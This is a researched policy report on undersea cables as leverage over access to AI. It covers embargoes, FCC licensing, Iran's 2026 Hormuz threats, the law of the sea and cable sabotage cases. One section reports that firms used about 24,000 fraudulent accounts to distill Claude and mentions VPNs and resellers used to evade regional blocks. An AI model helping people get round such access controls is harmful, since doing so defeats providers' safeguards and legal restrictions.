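The simulation's results are also of little use for judging access to AI, because it removes cables but leaves servers reachable. Under an American embargo, Brazil would still have EllaLink, a European-owned cable to Portugal, and SACS, which Angola Cables runs between Brazil and Angola. A tenth of SACS's 40 Tbps capacity would be enough to stream answers to 50 million people at once. Brazilians could use Claude or GPT in European data centres, unless the model companies also refused to serve them. A small Central American state whose only cables have American co-owners would be worse off. It could send data over land to its neighbours, but many of their cables are partly American-owned too.

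A partial test came in March 2022, when Cogent and Lumen, two American companies that run long-distance networks, decided to stop serving Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Russian operators moved to other carriers and the country stayed online. Russia has many land links to Europe and Asia, so an island might have fared worse.

### Britain's telegraph embargo

Porcellacchia and colleagues estimate that British-controlled cables carried about 65% of the world's telegraph messages in 1900. Britain used this control in its war against the Boer republics in southern Africa, censoring, rerouting or blocking telegrams to and from the region from October 1899. British officials wanted to suppress independent war reporting and disrupt the Boers' contacts with sympathisers in Europe. South of Aden, they banned all telegrams in cipher or a foreign language unless the messages went through London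 for approval.

The ban also affected countries that weren't at war. France and Germany had trouble reaching their own African colonies and protested. Both governments then paid for their own cables. Germany, which had laid almost no undersea cable before 1899, opened a direct line to New York in 1900.

Porcellacchia and colleagues find that, over 175 years of cable building, when military threats around the world rise by one standard deviation, countries on good terms with the dominant cable power build about 47% more cable, and those on bad terms build about 122% more. These are correlations, but they suggest that a state that uses its cables for coercion encourages others to stop relying on them.

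British telegraph censors could be more selective than a modern cable owner, because clerks could read most messages and coded ones stood out. Nearly all internet traffic is now encrypted, so a company that runs a cable can't pick out requests to an AI model by reading them. It could filter by destination address, but a user can hide the destination by sending data through a server in another country.

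### American landing licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, licenses every cable that lands in the country, more than 90 systems in all (Trusty 2026, *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*). It rewrote its rules in August 2025 and again on 25 June 2026 to keep companies under the control of a "foreign adversary" out of these cables.

The FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) takes its list of adversaries from the Commerce Department: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. A company counts as adversary-controlled if it is headquartered in one of these countries, and a 10% stake can be enough if it gives an adversary a say in important decisions. The FCC presumes that such a company isn't qualified to hold a licence. To overcome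 this, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the definition doesn't cover it, that a licence would pose no risk to national security, or that the security benefits would substantially outweigh the risks.

The FCC treats existing licence holders more leniently. When a company that already met the definition asks to renew or change its licence, the FCC sends the application to the executive branch for review instead of presuming it should be refused.

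The June 2026 vote extended control to the terminal equipment at each end of a cable. In 2025 the FCC had declined to license companies that own or run this equipment on other companies' cables. According to the FCC (2026), the equipment performs a cable system's most critical function and is among its most vulnerable parts. The table compares the two sets of rules, using details from Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures*.

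| Subject | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal equipment | No new leases that let adversary-controlled companies install, own or manage it | Owners and operators need a licence; most get one automatically, but adversary-controlled companies don't |
| Other equipment | None from the FCC's Covered List of companies and products it considers a security risk | No principal equipment that adversary-controlled companies design or make |
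| Cables to adversary countries | New ones presumed refused | To qualify for faster approval, a cable must not connect to one that lands there |
| Security review | Applications go to Team Telecom, a group of government agencies | Applicants that meet ten security standards are presumed exempt |

In the official notice, the FCC (2026) set 25 September 2026 as the start date but postponed many sections indefinitely.

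The FCC's 2025 rules determine who may own and equip cables that land in the United States, but they don't cut anyone off from AI. A Chinese carrier can still lease capacity on one of these cables if another company runs the terminal equipment, and a request from Shanghai can also reach California through Japan or Singapore. Baldock points out in *FCC clamps down on foreign adversaries in subsea cable rules* that the rules don't ban equipment used entirely outside US jurisdiction. Their main effect on access is to make a new direct cable between China and the United States very unlikely.

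Cuba's experience is closer to an embargo. The United States banned cable links with the island after the revolution of 1959, and Cuba got its first fibre-optic cable, from Venezuela, only in 2013. The United States lifted its ban on laying cables in 2016, but in 2022 it refused Cuba a connection to ARCOS-1, an American-owned system in the Caribbean, on national security grounds. Cuba got a second cable, to Martinique, in 2023. American refusals delayed Cuba's connection for years and made it more expensive, but they didn't prevent it.

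China's Commerce Ministry condemned the June measures, according to *FCC Tightens Grasp on Submarine Cable Oversight Amid Rising Security Concerns* (2026). A month later, asked about reported American concern over Chinese cable-laying in the Pacific, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that cables are civilian infrastructure and that treating them as a security issue undermines market rules and threatens global connectivity, according to Xinhua's *China rechaza politización del tema de cables submarinos* (2026). *Politicizing submarine cables will limit US digital growth* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that the US rules will hurt the United States because fewer suppliers mean higher costs and slower projects.

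### The SeaMeWe-6 contract

America's SubCom, France's Alcatel Submarine Networks and Japan's NEC long dominated the building of undersea cables. HMN Tech, a Chinese company that used to be part of Huawei, has competed with them since 2008, often on price, according to Blue Security's *Securing Our Data*. CSIS's *Safeguarding Subsea Cables* reports that HMN Tech supplied 18% of the total length of cable laid worldwide over four years, but was due to build only 7% of the cables then under development.

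American pressure has influenced who builds cables, and SeaMeWe-6 is the best-known case. Reuters reported in 2023 that HMN Tech had offered to build the cable for about $500 million, roughly a third less than SubCom's first offer. American officials lobbied the telecoms companies in the consortium, offered some of them training grants and warned that HMN Tech might face sanctions. SubCom lowered its price and won the contract.

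According to Porcellacchia and colleagues, China's three state-owned carriers then left the consortium and began a rival cable, Europe–Middle East–Asia, which HMN Tech would supply with the help of state subsidies. The price gap partly supports Global Times' point about costs, although the consortium, not the United States, paid the higher price.

Choosing the supplier gives a state less power than owning the cable. The supplier builds the system and may maintain it for years, which could let it spy, but the owners decide whose data the cable carries. A government that controls suppliers can more easily affect whether a poor country gets a cable at all. In 2021, after the United States raised security objections, the World Bank cancelled a tender for a cable to Pacific island states that HMN Tech was well placed to win. The project was delayed but survived, because the United States, Japan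 and Australia agreed to pay for the cable, with NEC as the supplier.

*Weaponized Interdependence or Shared Resilience?* warns that this rivalry is splitting the world's cable network in two. A country between Singapore and France could still benefit from having both SeaMeWe-6 and its Chinese-backed rival, if its operators are free to buy capacity on both and the cables don't run side by side through the Red Sea. If Washington or Beijing made countries choose one cable, the second would add little security.

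### Refusing the customer

AI companies already refuse service to whole countries. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of places where they offer their models, and the lists leave out China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. OpenAI told Chinese developers in June 2024 that it would block requests from unsupported places the following month, and it did not need to shut off or take over any cable to do so.

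AI companies can also refuse customers based on who owns them. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it doesn't serve. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore can therefore lose access to Claude while a neighboring company on the same cables keeps it.

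A government can legally require a model company to refuse service. US export controls halted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and lasted 19 days. This power belongs mainly to the government whose law binds the company, which may not be the country that hosts the data centre. If Japan closed a Google data centre in Tokyo, Google could serve its customers from elsewhere, but the United States could order Google to stop serving a country from any of its data centres.

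American export controls have mostly covered shipping chips abroad, so the rules have been less clear about foreigners who rent chips over the internet. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that supplying advanced chips to a cloud company can require a licence if the supplier knows the company will use them to train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the department control remote access to chips directly.

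China restricts foreign AI services at home and has begun to regulate the export of its own. Its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases.

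Under this draft, a Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model in a Kenyan data centre, but Kenyans could use the same model freely if it ran in China, which would leave them dependent on cables to reach it. The exemption for open-source releases reduces that dependence, because a Kenyan company can download a published model and run it in Kenya, where neither the Chinese government nor a cable owner can switch it off.

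### Whether blocking accounts makes an embargo pointless

A government that can order a model company to refuse customers seems to have little reason to use cables for the same purpose, because blocking accounts is much more selective. In the earlier example where AI makes up 1.6% of the data that crosses the sea, a cable embargo would stop about 60 bytes of other traffic for every byte of AI traffic. It would also do a poor job of stopping AI traffic, because text, unlike video, can get through on very little capacity.

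Blocking accounts is also cheaper than a cable embargo. It costs a government's AI companies their revenue from those customers. An embargo would also cost its cable owners their business with the target, and it would hurt the target's trading partners, as happened to France and Germany in 1899. In the United States, the law is another obstacle to an embargo. The main American sanctions act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, doesn't let the president block personal communications that transfer nothing of value, so Washington might have to rely on landing licences or pass a new law.

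The advantage is smaller when the decision is reversed. A company can restore an account in minutes, but the customer may not come back. A bank that lost access to its model for 19 days has a reason to keep a second one ready, perhaps an open model on its own servers. Germany similarly laid its own cables after the Boer War.

Even so, cables could give a government things that account blocks don't.

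States can use their access to cables to gather intelligence. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that British and American agencies tapped undersea cables at landing stations and copied data from the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres. Companies now encrypt far more of this traffic, but an observer can still see when a user contacts an AI service and how much data they exchange. Microsoft researchers found in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that the size and timing of encrypted messages can often reveal whether someone is asking a chatbot about a particular topic. A government can obtain much more by demanding records from an AI company under its jurisdiction.

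Being able to intercept traffic gives states a reason to own cables and to keep carrying other countries' data on them. An embargo moves the target's traffic to cables owned by others, where the embargoing state may no longer be able to see it. An embargo helps intelligence agencies only if they can also monitor the remaining routes, as Britain could in the First World War. After cutting Germany's own cables, it could read the German telegrams that had to pass through British hubs.

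Evasion is a bigger weakness of account blocks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude and train their own models on the answers. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 messages each, so a simple limit on heavy use would have missed many of them. Ordinary users in blocked countries use virtual private networks, which make their requests appear to come from elsewhere, or buy access from resellers.

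A cable embargo would do little to stop users from relaying their requests through other countries. If a company in Shanghai rents a server in Singapore and sends its requests from there, the cable from Singapore to the United States carries what looks like Singaporean data. The cable's owner has even less information to detect this than the AI company, which can at least see each account's requests and payment details. To stop relays with a cable embargo, the United States would also have to embargo Singapore and every other country that could host one.

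The remaining case is a government that wants to stop a country from using another state's AI. Washington can't order DeepSeek to refuse Brazilian customers, and Beijing can't order Anthropic to refuse Vietnamese ones, but either might try to block access through the cables it controls. The simulated embargoes suggest that a cable embargo would work better for the United States in Latin America than for China in Asia. But Brazilians could download DeepSeek's published models and run them at home, so an American embargo would slow down Brazil's whole internet without cutting off access to DeepSeek. China would find it easier to cut Vietnam off from Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models, but Vietnam has land routes through its neighbours and could move its data to cables that Chinese companies don't own.

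## Can states along the routes use cables as a threat?

A state can threaten cables it neither owns nor licenses if they pass near its coast. It can cut them, keep repair ships away, or demand fees and permits from the companies that run them. In 2026 Iran threatened to do all three in the Strait of Hormuz, the passage between Iran and Oman that connects the Persian Gulf to the Indian Ocean. It also threatened data centres and AI facilities in the Gulf states, some of which want to sell AI computing to the rest of the world.

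### Iran's threats in 2026

In March, the month after its war with the United States and Israel began, Iran struck two AWS data centres in the Emirates and damaged infrastructure near a third in Bahrain, according to a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, also published lists of targets that month. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf data centres* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, reports that they included cloud infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the Emirati AI company G42.

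In early May, Tasnim and Fars, news outlets with ties to the Guards, argued that the Gulf's cables lie in Iran's sovereign territory. According to the law firm Steptoe, Tasnim wanted foreign companies to pay for licences, large technology companies to operate under Iranian law, and only Iranian firms to be allowed to repair the cables. On 9 May a military spokesman said that Iran would "impose fees on internet cables", The National (2026) reports. On 18 May the Guards threatened to require permits. Dawn's *How IRGC's 'permit' threats may impact submarine cables in Hormuz?* (2026) notes that Iran didn't make clear whether the companies that lay, own, run or use the cables would have to pay.

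These statements may have slowed repairs. Windward, an Israeli ship-tracking company, said that Alcatel Submarine Networks had paused all repairs in the region after the 9 May statement and warned that new faults could become permanent. Alcatel had not answered The National's questions by publication. Windward's warning was probably too strong, because an Emirati company, e-Marine, handles repairs inside the Gulf.

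Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in June aimed at ending the war, but fighting resumed in mid-July, when Washington also reimposed a naval blockade (Naharnet, *US reports 'wave of strikes' on Iran as war returns*, 2026). By October most of the fighting had stopped again, though attacks on ships continued.

The October threats were more specific. On 11 October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told Iranian state television that cables, data centres and AI facilities could become targets if fighting resumed. He said Iran had not yet put them on its target list, according to EconoTimes' *Iran Guard Cites Hormuz Cables* (2026). On 21 October Yadollah Javani, a senior political official in the Guards, said Iran could target seven major cables under the strait if its own infrastructure came under attack.

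Two days later Reuters reported, citing two senior Iranian security officials, that Iran had drawn up detailed plans to hit Gulf cables if the United States and Israel attacked again. The officials did not say where or how Iran would hit them. One said Iran would also try to prevent repairs to prolong the disruption. Because the officials wanted their warning to reach Washington, the report is better evidence of what Iran wants its enemies to believe than of what its navy has prepared.

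Some ship movements suggest preparation for attacks on cables. Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report based on Windward's data. It describes three tankers under US sanctions and a small Iranian fishing boat in the Gulf of Oman, just outside the strait. One tanker circled above the 2Africa cable for four hours on 14 October and switched off its tracking system the next day. The fishing boat stayed over two other cables from 21 to 26 October. Windward thinks the ships may have been mapping the routes or placing explosives.

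There are innocent explanations too. Sanctioned tankers often switch off their trackers to hide where they load oil, a fishing boat may stay in one place for six days to fish, and nautical charts already mark cable routes so that ships don't anchor on them. Windward's best evidence is that the tankers sailed normally until they reached a cable corridor, but tracking data can't show what a crew does under water.

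There appear to be no public reports that Iran had cut a cable by 4 December 2026. That day, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* described new attacks on tankers and said that US forces had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones in the strait within a week. Steptoe considers accidental damage from mines and skirmishes the biggest threat to the cables. On 18 November, Pakistan's regulator reported a fault on SEA-ME-WE 5 about 11 km from shore (The Peninsula, *Pakistan says fault reported in international submarine cable system*, 2026). Nothing connects the fault to Iran, the same cable had failed earlier in the year, and faults are common so close to land.

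### How much data the strait carries

The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry group, responded to the May threats in its *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). It counts five active cable segments through the strait and, citing TeleGeography, puts their share of international bandwidth below 1%. By November, TeleGeography counted six cables, with three more under construction. Iran's figure of seven may include unfinished ones.

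The cables' positions matter more than their exact number. Mauldin (2026) explains in *Navigating Hostile Waters* that the owners laid all of them on the Omani side to avoid Iranian waters, so they run close together. The strait is also shallow, which makes the cables easier to reach with divers, drones or anchors.

Mauldin also lists the routes that each Gulf state would have left without these cables.

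| Country | Other routes |
|---|---|
| Bahrain, Qatar | Land links to Saudi Arabia |
| Kuwait | Land links to Saudi Arabia and Iraq |
| United Arab Emirates | Undersea cables at Fujairah, outside the strait, and land links |
| Saudi Arabia | Undersea cables in the Red Sea, which carry most of its international data |

Ynet and The Jerusalem Post's *Iran suspected of sending ships to map, operate against undersea internet cables* say that Iraq, Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar depend entirely on cables through the strait. This is probably true of their undersea connections, but not of all their connections. Iraq, for example, has land links to Turkey.

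Mauldin doubts that the land links could carry all the traffic from the undersea cables, but they could probably carry text requests to AI models if operators reserved some capacity for them. If all of Qatar's roughly three million residents read streamed answers at once, they would need about 240 Gbps, or three wavelengths on one fibre pair.

Repairs could take months. In March only one of e-Marine's five ships was inside the Gulf. At two weeks per repair, one ship would need twelve weeks to mend six cables, even without interference. In the Red Sea, where fighting and permit disputes interfered, repairs took six months after the 2024 cuts. After the September 2025 cuts, repairs took five months for three of the four cables, and the fourth was still out of service in March 2026.

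The figure of less than 1% covers only the Strait of Hormuz. It leaves out the cables that land at Fujairah, which is on the Gulf of Oman, where Windward saw the suspicious ships. It also leaves out the Red Sea, which Mauldin told Reuters carries about 3% of global international demand and around 10% of traffic between regions. Al Jazeera reported that nearly a fifth of global internet traffic passes through Bab al-Mandeb, the strait at the sea's southern end, and the Kiel model's figure for the Red Sea was 6.5%. These estimates measure different things, but by all of them the Red Sea is a bigger target than Hormuz.

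The Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement, captured territory near Bab al-Mandeb in September 2026, but Iran has not publicly said it plans to attack cables in the Red Sea.

### Why Gulf states that sell AI computing could lose more

The Gulf states could lose more than their share of bandwidth suggests, because AI computing earns a lot of money per unit of data. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, for OpenAI. A site of that size could power about half a million chips at two kilowatts each. If every chip generated 1,000 tokens a second and each token took 200 bytes to send, sending the site's output would take 800 Gbps, about 0.04% of the 2,259 Tbps of international bandwidth that Brodsky counts worldwide.

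The revenue would be proportionally much larger. OpenAI's reported contract with Oracle, worth $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, works out to about $13 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, each day of lost business would cost the owner of a one-gigawatt site about $36 million.

The small volume of data also makes exports of AI answers easier to protect. Eight wavelengths could carry 800 Gbps, and the Emirates have cables outside the Strait of Hormuz. Cutting only the cables in the strait would therefore probably not stop these exports, though it could slow transfers of training data and copies of models.

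Customers are harder to keep, because most can switch suppliers much faster than a Gulf company can replace them. A software firm in India that sends its requests to Abu Dhabi can send them to Europe or Japan instead, while the data centre's owner still has to pay for the building and its chips, which lose value every year. Customers legally required to keep their data in the Emirates can't switch, so they would lose the service if their connection failed.

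The threat of cable attacks can affect investment in the Gulf even if Iran never damages a cable. A company choosing a site for a data centre has to consider how likely war is over the following decade, and a lender or insurer may charge more for projects in the region. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute, a research centre in Washington, told Reuters that Iran wants Gulf governments and company executives to press President Trump over the risk to their investments.

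Data centres may be more attractive targets than cables. Andreas Krieg, who teaches security studies at King's College London, told Al Jazeera that an attacker can disable a data centre without destroying its servers, because the facility needs constant electricity, cooling and telecoms. He takes Rezaei's warning seriously but doubts that Iran could systematically destroy the Gulf's digital infrastructure. The March strikes fit this assessment, because they disrupted cloud services in two countries without ending the industry there.

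The figures for 2026 indicate that oil gives Iran more leverage than undersea cables do, although *Why Iran's threat against undersea cables could be a bigger weapon* (Eyal, 2026) suggests the reverse could be true. The Strait of Hormuz carried roughly a fifth of the world's oil before the war, and the flow fell from 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to US government estimates cited by EconoTimes. Much of that oil has no other way out, whereas most of the data can take other routes. Cables could eventually give Iran more leverage than oil if the Gulf's AI exports grow to tens of billions of dollars a year and the new land and sea routes fall behind schedule.

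### What the law of the sea allows

The main rules are in the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A coastal state's power over cables depends on how far they are from its shore.

| Zone | Distance from shore | Coastal state's power over cables | Who can prosecute someone who damages a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea | Up to 12 nautical miles | Can require permits, set conditions or refuse | The coastal state |
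| Exclusive economic zone and continental shelf | Usually up to 200 nautical miles | Can't block laying or repair, except through reasonable measures linked mainly to its natural resources | The state whose flag the ship flies, or the suspect's own country |
| High seas | Beyond the exclusive economic zone | None in the water; the shelf rules apply where the shelf extends further | The flag state, or the suspect's own country |

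The Strait of Hormuz is less than 24 nautical miles wide at its narrowest point, so that stretch lies entirely within the territorial seas of Iran and Oman. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign ships a right to pass through such straits but gives cables no similar right, and each state keeps control of the seabed on its own side.

Iran's claim to "absolute sovereignty over the bed and subsoil of its territorial sea" is therefore close to the ordinary rule. But it doesn't help Iran here, because the cables run through Omani waters, where only Oman can demand permits or fees. Iran can set conditions for the two cables that land on its coast, but it may not obstruct others that cross its continental shelf further into the Gulf. Eric Lavault, a former French naval officer, told AFP that Iran normally has no right to charge cables a toll.

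Iran signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but never ratified it, and the United States hasn't joined it. Most governments regard its central rules on cables as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty. In its 1993 law on maritime areas, Iran claims the power to regulate cable-laying throughout its exclusive economic zone. China's demand for repair permits in the South China Sea stems from the same kind of dispute.

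The law on punishing damage is weaker than the law on laying cables. The convention obliges every state to make it a crime for its ships and citizens to break a cable on purpose or through serious carelessness, but many states have never passed such a law. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country that has little interest in prosecuting. Beyond the territorial sea, a navy that sees a ship dragging its anchor across a cable usually can't board it without the flag state's consent.

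An older treaty, the 1884 convention on telegraph cables, helps a little. It lets a warship stop a vessel that it suspects of breaking a cable and check its papers, but only about 40 states have joined. The US Navy used this power in 1959, when it boarded the Soviet trawler *Novorossiysk* after several transatlantic cables broke off Newfoundland. The boarding party found no proof of intent, and the United States couldn't try the crew.

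War weakens the rules further. The 1884 convention does not restrict what warring states may do. Under the San Remo Manual of 1994, a widely used but non-binding guide to naval warfare, navies should take care to avoid damaging cables that don't exclusively serve the warring states. If Iran cut a cable in Omani waters while Oman stayed neutral, it would violate Oman's sovereignty. The cable's owners, and any bank or hospital that lost its connection, would have little chance of compensation.

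### Cable cutting in 1898 and 1914

In May 1898, during the Spanish–American War, American sailors and marines rowed close to shore at Cienfuegos, Cuba, and, under Spanish fire, cut two undersea cables to separate Spain's commanders from Madrid. They left a third cable intact, and the United States never completely isolated the island, although its ships cut more cables near Santiago and Guantánamo. In the Philippines, the American fleet cut the cable from Manila to Hong Kong.

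British companies owned several of these cables and sought compensation. An Anglo-American tribunal rejected their claims in 1923, ruling that a warring state could lawfully cut an enemy's communications even if a neutral company owned the cable. The modern equivalent would be a cable that Microsoft co-owns with a Gulf telecoms company.

Britain cut Germany's cables in the English Channel on 5 August 1914, within hours of declaring war. This forced German telegrams onto routes that Britain could monitor, and in 1917 British codebreakers read a German offer of an alliance to Mexico, which helped bring the United States into the war.

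Germany did the same with less success. In November 1914 a landing party from the cruiser *Emden* wrecked a cable station in the Cocos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, but the operators had already radioed for help, and an Australian warship destroyed the *Emden* the same day. In 1917 and 1918 German submarines also cut cables connecting Britain with the United States and Portugal, according to the International Cable Protection Committee. Britain had many more cables than Germany, so it could send its messages by other routes.

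The navies in these cases were already at war and wanted to disrupt the enemy's command or read its messages. None of them used the cables to extract a concession. The precedents suggest that cutting cables is most useful against an opponent with few routes, but they offer little evidence that threatening to cut them changes a government's policy.

### Suspected sabotage in the Baltic and around Taiwan

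The committee believes nobody has verified a case of state-sponsored cable sabotage since the Second World War, though it has no data of its own. Several recent cases have raised suspicion, and courts or investigators have examined five of them.

| Ship and date | Damage | What courts or investigators established |
|---|---|---|
| *Newnew Polar Bear*, October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecoms cables in the Baltic | China blamed a storm; Hong Kong, the flag state, charged the captain in 2025 |
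| *Yi Peng 3*, November 2024 | Two telecoms cables in the Baltic | Swedish investigators couldn't determine whether the crew acted deliberately |
| *Eagle S*, December 2024 | A power cable and four telecoms cables between Finland and its neighbours | A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction |
| *Vezhen*, January 2025 | A telecoms cable between Sweden and Latvia | Swedish prosecutors ruled out sabotage and blamed weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship |
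| *Hong Tai 58*, February 2025 | A cable between Taiwan and its Penghu islands | A Taiwanese court found that the captain acted deliberately and jailed him for three years |

The *Eagle S* and *Hong Tai 58* cases had different outcomes largely because of where the damage occurred. The *Eagle S*, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor for about 90 km and broke cables outside Finland's territorial sea. The Helsinki court therefore held that only the flag state or the officers' home countries could prosecute the officers. Finnish prosecutors appealed. The *Hong Tai 58*, a Togolese-flagged ship with a Chinese crew, broke the Penghu cable a few miles from the Taiwanese coast, where Taiwan's criminal law applies.

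The Taiwanese verdict is the strongest evidence of deliberate damage, but the court didn't establish that the Chinese government had ordered it. In the *Yi Peng 3* case, China let European officials aboard only as observers, which left the Swedish investigators with limited evidence. A flag state that might be responsible for the damage can therefore control much of the investigation.

These cases had little effect on internet users. The committee says service continued after the November 2024 cuts and that repair ships fixed both cables within two weeks. Even so, the cases alarmed governments, and NATO started a patrol mission called Baltic Sentry in January 2025.

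Frequent accidents make it easier to hide sabotage. The world has 150–200 cable faults a year, and people cause 70–80% of them by accident, mostly with anchors and fishing gear. This means a ship is close to an accidentally broken cable 105–160 times a year. A suspicious ship is therefore weak evidence of sabotage unless investigators find something else, such as an order to the crew. Governments sometimes make accusations before they have such evidence. *Undersea cable connecting Egypt and Syria has been cut* (Morales, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Syria's state telecoms operator blamed a "systematic sabotage campaign" for a cut in its cable to Egypt.

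### Five tests for coercion

A state that damages a cable coerces its target only if the target knows what the state wants and expects the harm to stop once it gives in. Whether coercion can work depends on how much the target relies on the cables and what it could use instead. It also depends on whether the state can limit the harm to the target (selectivity), whether it can plausibly deny responsibility, and how much damage it would do to itself.

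Deniability can weaken a threat, because a target that doesn't know who cut its cable doesn't know whose demands to meet. Secrecy protects the attacker from retaliation, so it suits a government that wants to harass a neighbour or test its defences. But a government that wants a concession has to let the target know, at least privately, that it is responsible.

| Test | Iran against the Gulf states | China against Taiwan | Russia against Baltic and North Sea states |
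|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | High in Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain; lower in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | Very high, because cables carry more than 99% of external traffic | High for islands; lower on the mainland |
| Substitutes | Land links, Fujairah and the Red Sea | Almost none if all cables fail | Many cables and land routes; frontier models run within the EU |
| Selectivity | Poor, because several countries share each cable | Fairly good, because neighbours can reroute | Poor in the crowded Baltic |
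| Deniability | Poor after its public threats | Good for one cable; none for all 14 | Good for single cuts |
| Harm to the coercer | Small loss of data; high risk of retaliation | Very high if cutting leads to war | Small loss of data; some risk to Kaliningrad |

Iran would lose less connectivity than its neighbours if it attacked the cables. It has land links to other countries, and its government has repeatedly shut down the internet itself during protests and wars. An attack would do Iran more harm by damaging its relations with Oman, which has often mediated between Tehran and Washington. Iran would also lose leverage, because Gulf governments would have less reason to lobby for restraint once it had broken their cables.

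For this reason the threat makes more sense as a deterrent than as a way to win new concessions. Iranian officials made it conditional on another attack, and one told Reuters that there would then be "no more red lines". A government under bombardment has little to lose by cutting cables, which makes the threat credible. There is little sign that it has changed American policy. On 4 December the US blockade was still in force, and CBS News reported that Trump thought new Israeli strikes would "make sense". Washington hadn't resumed large-scale strikes, but the cable threat was only one of many possible reasons, along with oil prices and the midterm elections.

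Iran's demand for fees would have been more selective than cutting cables, since Iran could in principle charge American companies and exempt others. But Iran has no legal authority over the cables in Omani waters, so it would have had to enforce the fees by threatening to damage the cables or attack repair ships. The demand therefore has the same weaknesses as the threat to cut cables.

China is in the strongest position to use cables as a threat, because Taiwan depends heavily on them and has few substitutes. The former Taiwanese legislator Hsu expects that cutting every cable would cripple the island's economy, and Nikolich and Gallo think China could prolong the outage by withholding repairs. But cutting all 14 cables would require a large operation that could not pass for an accident. Taiwan and the United States would probably treat it as the start of a war, and China would put its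 own trade and its supply of Taiwanese chips at risk. Chinese telecoms companies also own shares in some of the cables that land in Taiwan.

China can cut a single cable with much less risk than it would take in a blockade, and it can deny doing so. The *Hong Tai 58* case illustrates this, although nobody proved official involvement. But a single cut does little harm, because Taiwan can reroute traffic and most of its people would still reach Claude or GPT abroad. The outlying islands are more exposed because they have only a few cables each. To do enormous harm, China would need a blockade, which it couldn't deny. Delaying repair permits in the South China Sea partly avoids this problem, because China can single out one country and blame the delay on paperwork.

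Russia's targets are better protected. Most European countries have land links or many cables, and they can use models hosted within the EU, so a few cuts in the Baltic would hardly affect their access to AI. European governments have often suspected Russia of organising the damage to Baltic cables, but American and European intelligence officials told The Washington Post in January 2025 that accidents were more likely. The suspicion rests partly on how many incidents occurred in a short time, after years with few. Russia's growing use of old, badly maintained tankers to evade sanctions could explain this cluster even if nobody ordered the cables cut.

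Russia is also vulnerable to cable damage. It relies partly on a Baltic cable to connect Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and it reported damage to that cable around the time of the *Newnew Polar Bear* incident in 2023.

A few cuts can leave a remote island without a cable connection. Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic, has two undersea cables to the mainland. One failed in January 2022, and Norwegian police suspected human activity but closed the case for lack of evidence. An attacker who cut both cables would leave the roughly 2,500 residents dependent on satellites to reach any model abroad. But the attacker would gain little leverage over Norway, which could supply the islands by other means while ships repaired the cables.

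## How can a country keep its access to AI when cables are lost?

A country that can't rely on quick repairs or on other states' restraint can pay for more cables, keep a satellite link ready or run AI models domestically. A new cable protects every kind of traffic but usually takes at least three years. A satellite link can be ready within weeks, but it carries so little that someone has to decide which traffic goes first. A model run domestically keeps working without a link abroad, though it is usually weaker than the best foreign models and doesn't restore payments or email.

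### New cables and who pays for them

Companies will spend about $4 billion a year on new cables over the next four years, according to an estimate cited by The Economist, and most of the money will come from big internet companies. Google has invested in at least 35 cables and owns 18 of them outright. Older cables needed many partners. In 1999, 92 telecoms companies shared the $1.3 billion cost of SEA-ME-WE 3, and the route stayed close to the Asian coast to reach all their customers. A company that pays for a cable alone can run it across open ocean between its own data centres.

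| Route | What it avoids | Where it runs instead | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo and Bifrost | South China Sea | Indonesian waters | In service since 2025 |
| Blue-Raman | Egypt | Israel and Jordan by land, then the Red Sea | Under construction |
| Project Waterworth | Red Sea and South China Sea | South Atlantic and Indian Ocean | In development |
| Far North Fiber | Red Sea and Strait of Malacca | The Northwest Passage, north of Canada | Planned for 2029 |
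| Polar Connect | Red Sea and Strait of Malacca | The Arctic Ocean, north of Greenland | Proposed, for about 2031 |
| Thailand–United States | South China Sea | Not yet decided | Feasibility study |

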